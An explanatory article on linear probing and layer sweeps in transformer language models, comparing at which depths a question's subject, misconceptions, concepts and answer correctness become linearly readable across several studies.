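# Where in a language model linear probes can read a question's subject and its answer

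## What a linear probe reads and what a layer sweep measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. The network itself stays unchanged. If a probe can predict from the activations at some point in the network that a question is about anatomy, then the question's subject is readable at that point. In a layer sweep, researchers train a separate probe at every layer and compare the scores.

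In language models, layer sweeps usually find that the subject of a question becomes readable within the first layers, while the answer, or the truth of a statement, becomes readable later and is read most accurately in the middle-to-late layers. The early layers are not necessarily the best place to read the subject, because a label can become readable at layer 3 and a probe may still read it more accurately at layer 20.

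### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). A model can answer questions by predicting tokens because its training text contains many questions followed directly by their answers, which makes an answer a likely continuation of a question (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability.

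Modern language models are transformers. A transformer first swaps each token for a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two working parts. Attention computes, for each token, a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it. The feedforward block is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from:

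new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. This running total is the residual stream, as described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At layer 10, a token's vector is its embedding plus everything the first ten layers have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities for the next token.

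Attention is the only component that brings in information from other tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*, transformer chapter). In these models, that information comes only from earlier tokens, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the question, and only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole prompt. Researchers therefore commonly probe only the last token's vector, a practice called last-token readout.

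### The probe itself

At one layer and one token position, the probe computes

softmax(W h + b)

where h is the activation vector, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. Each row of W amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and the class scores high when h points that way. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the largest is the probe's prediction. With only two classes, the whole thing reduces to one direction and a cut-off.

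Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network. They also note that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. If two layers score differently, an unlucky training run is therefore an unlikely reason.

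Overfitting is a more serious worry. A probe that sorts vectors of 4,096 numbers into 57 subjects has more than 233,000 weights, often far more than the number of training questions. Researchers usually penalise large weights to reduce overfitting, and they always need to score the probe on questions left out of its training.

### A sweep, step by step

Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) ran a typical layer sweep in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*. They probed six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics questions, including 1,869 from Eedi, a collection of multiple-choice questions for diagnosing students' errors. One question asks the student to solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7. The options are (A) 2 ≤ n, (B) 10 ≤ n, (C) n ≤ 10 and (D) −4 ≤ n, and the correct answer is B.

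The sweep begins with the choice of a label, and this one question can carry at least four.

| Label | What the probe has to predict | Value for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Input metadata | A property of the question itself, such as its subject or topic | Linear inequalities |
| Answer letter | Which option letter is right | B |
| Answer content | What the right answer says | 10 ≤ n |
| Correctness | Whether a given answer is right | Yes for B, no for A, C and D |

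The label in the first row can be assigned without solving the question. The other three all depend on the solution, but they are different labels, and papers do not always distinguish them. Shuffling the options changes the letter of the answer but not its content. Correctness is defined only when the prompt contains a proposed answer, so Kavuri and colleagues built four prompts from each question, one per option, and read the vector at the option's last token. The letter is defined only once the prompt lists the options. As expected, when they probed for the letter using the question alone, the scores stayed between 0.26 and 0.29, close to the chance level of 0.25.

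Kavuri and colleagues divided the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other four. On Eedi, they kept all questions on the same narrow topic (there are 757 topics) in the same part, so that a probe could not score well by matching a test question to a near-copy from training. The groups must be finer than the labels, because if the probe had to predict the topic, holding out whole topics would test it on classes absent from its training data. For a second dataset, where the label was the mathematical concept behind a question, they grouped by individual question instead.

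Then the researchers run every prompt through the frozen model and save the chosen token's vector after each layer, along with the embedding, which counts as layer 0. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 33 vectors per prompt. Storing them on disk mainly saves time, because fitting a probe takes many passes over the data. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second through one of their networks, but could read stored activations for 6,000 images per second.

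Kavuri and colleagues rescaled each coordinate using the average and spread of the training data, then fitted a separate logistic regression (the formula above) for each layer and each of the five splits. This takes 165 probes per label in Llama-3.1-8B. Because each probe is fitted independently, the direction that marks "linear inequalities" at layer 5 may differ greatly from the one at layer 25. A high score at both layers therefore does not mean that the model holds the information in the same form throughout.

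Finally, Kavuri and colleagues averaged the test scores over the five splits and plotted them against relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, so that 26-layer and 42-layer models share an axis. Three out of four Eedi options are wrong, so a probe that labels everything "wrong" is 75% accurate but useless. They therefore rely mainly on macro-F1, which averages a classification score equally over the classes and is about 0.5 for random guessing on this task. Sweeps for truth or correctness often use AUROC instead, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one and is also 0.5 for random guessing.

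### Peak layer and emergence layer

A sweep produces a whole curve, and papers tend to boil it down to one or two numbers. The peak layer is the layer whose probe scores highest. The emergence layer is the first layer whose score reaches

chance + r × (peak − chance)

where r is a share that the researcher picks, often 0.8. If the peak is no better than chance, there is no emergence layer.

An example with made-up accuracies shows how the two can differ. Suppose a 32-layer model reads multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each with four options, and every prompt ends with the same token. Chance accuracy is 1/57 (about 0.02) for the subject and 0.25 for the answer letter.

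| Layer | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (57 classes) | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Answer letter (4 classes) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The subject peaks at 0.95, so its 80% threshold is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.93, or about 0.76. Assuming that layers 1 and 2 fall short of that, the subject emerges at layer 3, a relative depth of 0.09. The letter peaks at 0.65, so its threshold is 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.57. Again assuming lower scores in the layers left out, it emerges at layer 20, a relative depth of 0.63. The subject is also most readable at layer 20, so looking only at emergence would give the misleading impression that it belongs to the early layers.

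In real models, a probe can pass a threshold many layers before it peaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kavuri and colleagues found that probes for 25 mathematical concepts, such as profit or simple interest, passed the 80% threshold at layer 5 and peaked at layer 32, the last.

Subtracting chance makes labels with different numbers of classes easier to compare. An accuracy of 0.30 is a strong result with 57 subjects but only slightly above chance with four answer letters. The formula does have two weaknesses.

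The result can depend heavily on r. Kavuri and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, for the misconception behind a wrong option. The label emerged at a relative depth of 0.06 with r at 0.6, at 0.53 with r at 0.8, and at 0.92 with r at 0.9. The result will always depend on r in this way when a curve jumps early and then rises slowly to the end, and no single value of r is right for such a curve.

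The formula gives an emergence layer even when there is almost no signal. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the letter probes given the question without its options peaked at 0.262. This puts the threshold at 0.260 and the emergence layer at 15. That result is almost certainly noise, though it could be mistaken for a finding about the middle of the network. An emergence layer therefore means little unless the peak is reported with it.

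*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) measures emergence differently. It defines a "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples makes its steepest single jump. The probe score is the dot product of the activation vector with the probe's direction, so it depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Unlike accuracy, it can be calculated for a single prompt. For truthfulness, the belief point was layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. Neither figure is comparable with an 80% emergence layer, although both could be described as "where the concept emerges".

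### Why a score can rise when no new input arrives

The model receives the whole prompt at layer 0, so it can seem odd that a probe at layer 20 would do better than one at layer 3.

Alain and Bengio start from the same puzzle. Under the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Each layer of a network depends on the input only through the layer before it, so the information about any label cannot increase with depth. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could read them quickly enough to spot the lion in time.

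A linear probe can score poorly on information that is present in the activations, because its score reflects how accessible the information is to a linear classifier. For example, suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they are equal and "no" otherwise. The vector determines the label, but the two "yes" points lie at opposite corners of a square and the two "no" points lie at the other corners, so no straight line separates them. If a later layer adds a third coordinate equal to a × b, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", a linear probe is right every time. The later layer has done part of the decoding without adding information, which feedforward blocks can do.

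In a transformer, probe accuracy can rise with depth for a second reason, which may well be the bigger one for last-token readout. The data processing inequality applies to the vectors of all the tokens in a layer taken together, but a probe reads only one of them. At layer 0, the last token's vector is just that token's embedding. If every prompt ends with a colon, for example, this vector contains no information about the question, which is why both rows of the invented table start at chance. Attention then copies information from earlier tokens into the last position, so information about the label increases with depth there, even though the layer as a whole has gained none. A rising curve can therefore mean that the model computed something or only that attention copied information from earlier tokens, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

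The difference between information being present and being accessible also underlies a long-running dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, describes probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and a label. Some researchers have argued that, on this view, the most complex probe is best, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. Others object that a powerful probe may do the task itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of probing as measuring how easy a label is to decode, which is different from building the best possible classifier. The second position seems clearly right for a layer sweep. If the sweep were meant to measure total information, we would already know from the data processing inequality that no layer, taken as a whole, can beat layer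 0.

How much a small two-layer network improves on a linear probe varies with the label. Kavuri and colleagues compared the two on misconceptions and mathematical concepts. For misconceptions, the networks usually did slightly worse than the linear probes and at best gained 0.012 in macro-F1. For mathematical concepts, they gained between 0.007 and 0.032.

Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because researchers fit the probe after the model is trained and it has no connection to the model's output. Palit and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Gemma-2-2B by tracing which internal features fed a toxicity probe and which fed the prediction of the next token. Switching off the features that fed only the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the predicted token. Switching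 off the features that fed only the prediction changed the token every time and left the toxicity score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where switching off the features that fed only the probe changed the predicted token in a quarter of cases.

### From image classifiers to next-token prediction

The first layer sweeps showed a much simpler pattern than sweeps of language models do. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the same categories the networks sort images into. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers, and 31% after the sixteenth and last block. Between the first and last blocks, the error fell at every step except one, where it rose by one percentage point. Probe error fell similarly smoothly in Inception v3, another image classifier, and in a small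 network for handwritten digits.

Even before the digit network was trained, when its weights were still random, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. Some of the rise in a probe's accuracy with depth may therefore not come from training.

Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising, because nothing in the training requires the middle layers to be linearly separable. The end of the curve is easier to explain, because the last step of an image classifier is itself softmax(W h + b), with the image categories as its classes. Training therefore pushes the last layer towards a form from which a linear classifier can read the same label that the probe is trained to predict, and the layers before it improve along the way.

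A language model also has a linear readout at the end, but its classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. Training does not reward the last layer for keeping "this is an anatomy question" in an easily readable form. Jurafsky and Martin describe the residual stream as representing the current token in the early layers and, usually, the following token in the highest ones. A label that helps with the prediction at an intermediate stage may therefore be most readable in the middle layers. The answer letter is a special case because it is the next token after a prompt that ends with "Answer:". Even then, the last layer is suited to reading out the letter the model is about to produce, which may differ from the probe's label, the correct letter.

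*Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear demonstration of the difference, again with images. Chen and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next pixel of a picture, without category labels, and then probed every layer for the category. They averaged the vectors over all positions instead of taking the last one. The scores rose until about the middle of the network and then declined. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the best layer of a 48-layer model reached 96.3%, and the final layer scored 2.4 percentage points lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that each position first gathers context from the rest of the picture, and that later layers then use this context to predict one pixel. They offer this as a possible explanation of the curve and did not test it directly. OpenAI's own summary of the work,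 *image gpt*, describes the decline as mild, which fits the 2.4-point drop, since a probe could still read most of the category information at the final layer.

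## Subject and answer probed in the same models

The layers where probes can read a question's subject and its answer are easiest to compare when one study probes for both in the same models. Across studies, a difference in depth may come from the models, the prompts or the choice of token. Two studies compare something close to a question's subject with something close to its answer, one using linear probes and the other examining how activation vectors cluster.

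### Misconceptions, concepts and correctness

The linear probes come from Kavuri and colleagues, who compared correctness with two other labels. On Eedi, the other label was the misconception behind a wrong option. For the inequality 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, Eedi links option A (2 ≤ n) to using an operation instead of its inverse. Most misconceptions in Eedi occur only once or twice, so they kept the 23 with at least 15 examples each, which left 565 wrong options. Other misconceptions on the list include rounding down instead of up and failing to reflect a shape across a mirror line.

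The study's second dataset was 3,846 word problems from MathQA, a collection of multi-step mathematics questions with five options each. Each problem's label was the main concept it requires, such as ratios, simple interest or relative speed. The 25 concepts are the study's closest equivalent to a question's subject.

Each prompt has three lines, which give a topic, the question and one answer option. The probe reads the last token of the option. In a second version, the prompt stops after the question and the probe reads the question's last token. The topic line is narrow for Eedi ("Solve linear inequalities in one variable...") and very broad for MathQA, where it names one of six categories such as physics or geometry. The topic line never contains the label, although a word from the concept's name appears in the text of about 10% of the MathQA examples.

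The probes read both labels well above chance. With an option in the prompt, the misconception probes were right 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most frequent misconception. The concept probes were right 82% to 84% of the time, compared with 15.8% for always guessing the most frequent concept.

Misconceptions and concepts emerged in earlier layers than correctness. At the 80% threshold, misconceptions emerged at relative depths of 0.28 to 0.53, and correctness on the same dataset at 0.57 to 0.96. On MathQA, concepts emerged at 0.14 to 0.33 and correctness at 0.69 to 1.00. This order held in every model except one, where correctness on MathQA never rose above chance and so had no emergence layer.

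### Early emergence without an early peak

The layers where probe accuracy peaks do not support the conclusion that misconceptions are best read from the early layers and correctness from the late ones.

| Model (layers) | Misconception emerges | Misconception peaks | Correctness emerges | Correctness peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | 11 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 9 | 27 | 24 | 25 |
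| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | 19 | 35 | 25 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 11 | 27 | 18 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 9 | 32 | 27 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | 15 | 42 | 24 | 42 |

In all six models, the misconception probe scored highest at the last layer or the one before it. Correctness is also usually most readable near the end of the network, though in four of the models the correctness probe peaked earlier than the misconception probe.

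The misconception curves rise steeply in the first few layers and then climb slowly, so whether misconceptions or correctness emerges first depends on the threshold. Misconceptions reach 60% of the peak much earlier, at 0.04 to 0.21, compared with 0.43 to 0.61 for correctness. At 90%, the order reverses in two of the six models. Misconceptions reach that threshold at 0.92 and correctness at 0.69 in Qwen2.5-3B, and at 1.00 and 0.95 in Gemma-2-9B.

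For concepts, the order holds at every threshold from 60% to 90%, in all five models where the comparison is possible. But early emergence doesn't mean an early peak here either.

| Model (layers) | Concept, with an option: emerges / peaks | Concept, question alone: emerges / peaks | Correctness: emerges / peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | 6 / 26 | 2 / 18 | none / 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 4 / 28 | 2 / 23 | 28 / 28 |
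| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | 12 / 17 | 1 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 5 / 15 | 1 / 20 | 28 / 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 5 / 32 | 1 / 14 | 30 / 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | 7 / 19 | 4 / 20 | 40 / 40 |

With an option in the prompt, the concept probe peaked at the last layer in three models and near the middle in the other three. The exact peak layer is not very informative, because the concept curves are nearly flat after their early rise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had passed 0.66 macro-F1 by layer 6 and peaked at 0.734 at layer 32. On curves this flat, small differences in score determine the peak layer, and concept scores varied by up to 0.053 between the five test splits. Most of the concept information appears to be readable early and to stay readable to the end. The late peak of the misconception curves is more meaningful, since in Llama-3.1-8B they did not reach the 90% threshold until layer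 22.

The column for the question alone shows how much the choice of prompt and token matters. When the probe read the question's last token, concepts emerged within the first four layers of every model, probably because the words of a question indicate its concept. When the prompt also included an option and the probe read the option's last token, concepts emerged at layers 4 to 12, because attention first has to bring the concept over from the question. Concept scores were also higher for the question alone in all six models, by 0.027 to 0.054. The version with an option is the fairer comparison with correctness, because correctness can only be read once there is an option to judge.

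### Is a misconception more like a subject or an answer?

The probes predicted the misconception behind a wrong option about as well from the question alone as with the option included, even though identifying it might seem to require working through the problem. From the question alone, they were right 40% to 45% of the time, slightly less often than with the option in most models and slightly more often in Llama-3.2-3B. The question-only probes were at a disadvantage on 53 of the 391 questions, where different wrong options carry different misconceptions but the probe has to give the same prediction for each.

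Kavuri and colleagues consider this result consistent with models encoding likely errors as they read a question, but acknowledge that part of the signal may come from general properties of the question. Those properties could well explain most of it. A question about mirror lines makes a reflection error likely, whether or not the model represents any errors. Testing on unseen topics doesn't rule this out, because Eedi's topics are narrow. The 565 examples span 188 topics but only 69 broader subjects, so a probe could learn what rounding questions look like from one topic and apply it to another. If so, misconceptions appear to emerge early largely because the subject does.

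The question alone was not enough to predict the correct letter reliably on either MathQA or Eedi. On MathQA, which has five letters, the scores were 0.231 to 0.236 against a chance level of 0.20. The probes were therefore unlikely to be picking up a pattern in the answer key, such as B being right more often for certain topics.

The check can't show whether a model has worked out the answer by the end of the question, because even a correct answer doesn't determine the letter until the options appear. Testing that would require a probe for the answer's content, which this study didn't include. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) does treat the winning content and the letter as separate targets.

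### How much weight can the correctness result bear?

The correctness probes were weak. On Eedi, their accuracy was 74.3% to 78.9%, and in three of the six models it was below the 75% that labeling every option incorrect would give. On MathQA, their accuracy was 80.1% to 82.0%, compared with 80% for labeling every option incorrect. The probes look slightly better on macro-F1, which peaked at 0.575 to 0.706 on Eedi, but these scores are still modest given that chance is 0.5.

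The emergence layer is unreliable when a probe's peak score is close to chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the correctness probe on Eedi peaked at a macro-F1 of 0.575, which is 0.075 above chance. It passed the 60% threshold (0.545) at layer 14 but the 70% threshold (0.5525) only at layer 25. A difference of 0.0075 between thresholds therefore moved the emergence layer by 11 layers, while scores varied by up to 0.035 between test splits. On MathQA, two of the five models with an emergence layer for correctness peaked only about 0.02 above chance, so those two results provide almost no evidence.

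Macro-F1 may also hide some of the signal. When most options are wrong, a probe tends to predict "wrong" unless the evidence is strong, and always predicting "wrong" gives a macro-F1 of 0.44 on MathQA. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.477, which counts as below chance but might still reflect a faint ability to tell right options from wrong ones. AUROC would be a better test because it measures only whether right options tend to score higher than wrong ones. The correctness curves might also start to rise earlier with AUROC.

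The best evidence comes from the two models with the strongest correctness signal on Eedi, Qwen2.5-7B (0.695) and Gemma-2-9B (0.706). Misconceptions emerged at 0.39 of the network's depth in Qwen and 0.36 in Gemma, and correctness emerged at 0.64 and 0.57. Misconceptions still came first, but the gap was 0.21 to 0.25 of the depth, compared with more than 0.5 in three of the weaker models. Weak probes may explain some of the very late emergence in the other models.

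Finding the subject and finding the answer also differ in difficulty, whichever metric is used, because a model can recognise an interest problem without being able to solve it. Correctness scores tended to rise with model size, perhaps because the smaller models often didn't know the answer. However, the three largest models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, so the effects of size and compression can't be separated. Sweeping only the questions each model answers correctly would make the comparison between subject and answer fairer.

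### Clusters of exam questions

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared subjects and answer letters directly, but without linear probes. They took up to 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in total, from MMLU, a standard test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. They ran these questions through six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and, at every layer, looked for clusters among the vectors of the prompts' last tokens.

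Their algorithm uses each vector's 16 nearest neighbours to estimate how crowded the space around it is. Each local peak in crowding starts a cluster, and every other vector joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour in a more crowded spot. The algorithm then merges two clusters if the dip in crowding between their peaks is too shallow to be statistically reliable. It doesn't use the subjects or letters, which the researchers compare with the clusters only afterwards.

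They measure the match with the Adjusted Rand Index, which looks at every possible pair of questions. A pair agrees if its two questions share both a cluster and a subject, or share neither. The index is

(agreeing pairs − agreeing pairs expected by chance) / (all pairs − agreeing pairs expected by chance)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. It needs to correct for chance because about 97% of pairs would agree even if the questions were sorted into 57 clusters at random, since two random questions rarely share a subject or a cluster.

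Doimo and colleagues compared models prompted with no examples, models prompted with up to five solved examples, and models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on MMLU questions.

| Model (layers) | Best match with subjects, five examples | Layer of best match | Match with letters in later layers, five examples | Match with letters in later layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 0.82 | 4 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
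| Llama-3-70B (80) | 0.72 | 7 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 0.63 | 5 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

The subject clusters in the early layers are remarkably clean. In Llama-3-8B, 75 of the 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their questions from a single subject. Related subjects also sat close together, with medicine near biology and physics near chemistry. (An appendix gives lower values for the other two models, 0.65 and 0.53, but the pattern is the same.)

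The number of clusters then drops sharply around the middle of the network, from 60 or 70 to between 10 and 20 in Llama-3-8B. The clusters match the answer letters only after this drop, most clearly in the fine-tuned models. The results were similar on a second set of about 6,700 questions, mostly in science subjects. In Llama-3-8B, the match with subjects exceeded 0.8 before layer 17, and the match with letters in the fine-tuned model reached about 0.15 after that layer.

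### Do the examples give the subject away?

The high subject scores depend on the examples in the prompt. With no examples, the index stayed below 0.27 in every model, and in Llama-3-8B it formed a broad plateau up to layer 13 instead of a sharp early peak. Doimo and colleagues conclude that a longer, relevant prompt helps models identify the subject earlier and more accurately.

The vectors may also cluster by subject because the prompts share text. The examples come from a part of MMLU that has exactly five per subject. The paper doesn't say outright that each question gets the examples from its own subject, but it suggests this by mentioning the five per subject when it describes the sampling and by calling the longer prompts "contextually relevant". If so, every anatomy prompt contains the same five anatomy questions and differs only in the sixth, and this shared text alone could make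 their vectors cluster together.

Shared text could account for the whole increase, from about 0.25 to 0.82 in Llama-3-8B. The match improves as the number of examples grows, but both explanations predict this. Both also predict that related subjects will be close together, because the examples for biology and medicine would resemble each other too. Giving each question examples from other subjects would distinguish the two explanations. If the clusters still followed the subject of the final question, the model would have to be getting it from the question itself.

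The result without examples avoids this problem but is much weaker. It also depends on how strictly the algorithm merges clusters. In Llama-3-8B, the index without examples falls from 0.28 with no merging to 0.02 with strict merging, while with five examples it stays between 0.72 and 0.82. The study therefore gives good evidence that something about the subject affects the early layers, but the sharp peak around layer 4 may come more from the prompts than from how the model reads a single question.

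### Why clusters and probes can disagree

Clustering depends on the distances between vectors, which reflect every direction in the space, while a linear probe can ignore all directions except the useful ones. Suppose each question's vector has two coordinates. The first is +1 for anatomy and −1 for law, and the second is +10 or −10 depending on the answer. The vectors form two clusters far apart, one for each answer, and each cluster contains both anatomy and law questions. A linear probe can still identify the subject every time by putting all its weight on the first coordinate.

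The two studies seem to disagree about subjects. In the cluster study, clusters match subjects best at layers 4 to 7, and the match then declines. In Kavuri and colleagues' study, the concept probes never peaked before layer 14. The comparison is loose because the models and labels differ, but both results can be true, because the subject could stop being the main influence on the distances between vectors while remaining just as easy for a probe to read.

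Weak clusters don't rule out a linearly readable answer. Doimo and colleagues point out that vectors can all lie on the correct side of a boundary but crowd too close to it to form separate clusters. In their experiments, Llama-3-8B gets about 65% of MMLU questions right when given five examples, and it picks each letter by applying a linear readout to its final vector. The correct letter must therefore be linearly readable at the end of the network with about 65% accuracy, far above the 25% expected by chance. Yet the index measuring how well clusters in the later layers match the letters is below 0.05.

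It is also unclear which letters the clusters were compared with. The main text describes them as MMLU's answers, but the appendix describes them as the model's predictions. The two differ on every question the model gets wrong, which is a third of them.

### Related comparisons

Several newer studies find a similar order with labels less closely related to subject and answer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used linear probes on a small model that completes patterns of the form ABA or ABB. The study trained each probe on one rule to detect whether a certain token was the correct answer, then tested it on the other rule, where the opposite role is correct. On the new rule, a probe that had learned the token's role (A or B) would always be wrong, while one that had learned whether the token was the answer would always be right. The probes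 tracked the role 100% of the time up to layer 4 and the answer 100% of the time from layer 7.

The switch is unusually clean, partly because the two scores always add up to 100%, so one has to fall as the other rises. The role and the answer also coincide during training, and the probe learns whichever is easier to separate. A probe trained specifically to find the role might still be able to read it at layer 7.

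*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable change for true and false statements. It compares a general direction, which works for statements with and without negation, to one that works for plain statements but gets negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the second direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction explained the larger share. A truth probe in an early layer can therefore score well on plain statements without detecting truth in general. It may only detect, say, that "Paris" and "France" go together, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

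*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested eight models, including some that aren't transformers. The experiment garbled the entity in a factual prompt, then restored only the plus and minus signs of the original activations at one early layer. This brought back a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the right answer. Reading the answer directly from the signs worked best much later, at 74% to 89% of the model's depth, with an accuracy of 68% to 80%. These results support the claim that the early signs identify the entity well enough for later layers to find the answer. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the answer's content is present in the earliest layers.

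These results all concern the order in which labels become readable or dominant. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys peak layers more broadly, across 25 small models with at most 581 million parameters. In text classification, 42.2% of runs peaked in the first third of the network, while the peaks for multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over the early, middle and late layers. Encoder-decoder models, which read the whole text with one stack of layers and write with another, peaked early on classification and later on multiple-choice questions.

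This is only indirect evidence about subjects in today's chatbots. Only one of the four classification datasets, a set of news articles, is labeled by topic. The others cover sentiment, emotions and bank customers' requests. The researchers tested GPT-style models, which predict one token at a time, only on multiple-choice questions. The early peaks also depended heavily on which vector the researchers used. With the average of all token vectors, 61.1% of runs peaked early, but with the vector of a single summary token, 66.8% peaked late.

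A probe's performance can have a true peak in the early layers when the label appears word for word in the prompt. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) describes a probe that identifies which news source a user's query mentions, so that a search system can filter its documents. The probe worked better on the first layers than on the middle ones, which the paper attributes to the source's name being in the query.

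## Why the subject of a question can be read in the early layers

The words of a question usually reveal its subject. A question containing "artery" is probably about anatomy, and one containing "plaintiff" is almost certainly about law. A program that only counts words could therefore sort many exam questions by subject. A linear probe on the early layers can do much the same, because its calculation is a form of word counting.

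### How a linear probe counts words

The simplest case is a probe that reads the average of all the token vectors at layer 0. Suppose a question has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ. Let e(x) be the embedding of token x, and let w be the probe's weights for one subject. Leaving out the constant b, the score for that subject is

w · (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σ w · e(xᵢ)

Averaging the embeddings and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the second form to define a linear probe on averaged activations. Each word adds the same amount, w · e(word), to the sum wherever it appears in the question, so the score depends only on how often each word occurs and on the length of the question.

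The question "Which artery supplies the stomach?" has six tokens, including the question mark. If the anatomy weights are 9 for "artery", 6 for "stomach", 1 for "supplies" and 0 for the rest, the anatomy score is 16/6, or about 2.7. If the law weights for the same three words are −3, −2 and 1, the law score is about −0.7, so the probe picks anatomy. Swapping the nouns to get "Which stomach supplies the artery?" makes the question strange, but it is still about anatomy and both scores stay the same.

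Some models, including GPT-2, also add a vector for each token's position to its embedding. After averaging, these position vectors contribute a term that depends only on the question's length, so the probe still can't use word order.

The probe is less flexible than an ordinary word-counting program because it can't set each word's weight separately. It has only 4,096 weights per subject, while Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Words with similar embeddings get similar weights, which is mostly an advantage for identifying subjects. If "artery" appears in the training questions and "vein" doesn't, the probe can still count "vein" as a sign of anatomy.

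This only works if words on the same topic have similar embeddings. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that learns to fill in missing words in artificial documents, where each document mixes a few topics and each topic has its own words. It proves that when attention is fixed to give every token equal weight, the best embeddings have larger dot products, on average, between words on the same topic. This makes sense because knowing a document's topic makes a missing word easier to predict.

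The proof unrealistically assumes that documents are infinitely long and that topics have no words in common. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. Its embedding of "frog" is closer to "toad" and "lizard" than to "algebra" or "mozart".

### How the subject reaches the last token

Most of the studies in the previous section probe only the last token. When every prompt ends with a colon, a last-token probe performs at chance at layer 0, because its input there is always the same embedding, e(":").

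One attention head is enough to change this. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix M, takes a weighted average of the results, and adds that to the last token's vector. If the head gives all n tokens equal weight, the new vector is

h = e(":") + (1/n) Σ M e(xᵢ)

and the probe's score becomes

w · h = w · e(":") + (1/n) Σ (Mᵀw) · e(xᵢ)

The first term is the same for every prompt, so the constant b can absorb it. The second term is the word-counting formula again, with Mᵀw in place of w. Accuracy can therefore rise within a single layer from chance to nearly the level that averaged embeddings allow, without the model inferring anything about the question.

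A head in Llama-3.1-8B can pass on only 128 independent numbers. That is enough in principle to separate 57 subjects, because a linear classifier needs at most 56 directions to do so. Each layer also has 32 heads. However, a given head may not pass on the right directions, because training never optimised M for subject probes.

Real heads don't weight every token equally, but this doesn't affect the argument much. A head that attends more to "artery" than to "the" still produces a word count, with informative words counting for more. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that some heads, especially in the lower layers, come close to plain averaging. They spend at most 10% of their attention on any single word, so their output is roughly an unordered mix of the words in the sentence.

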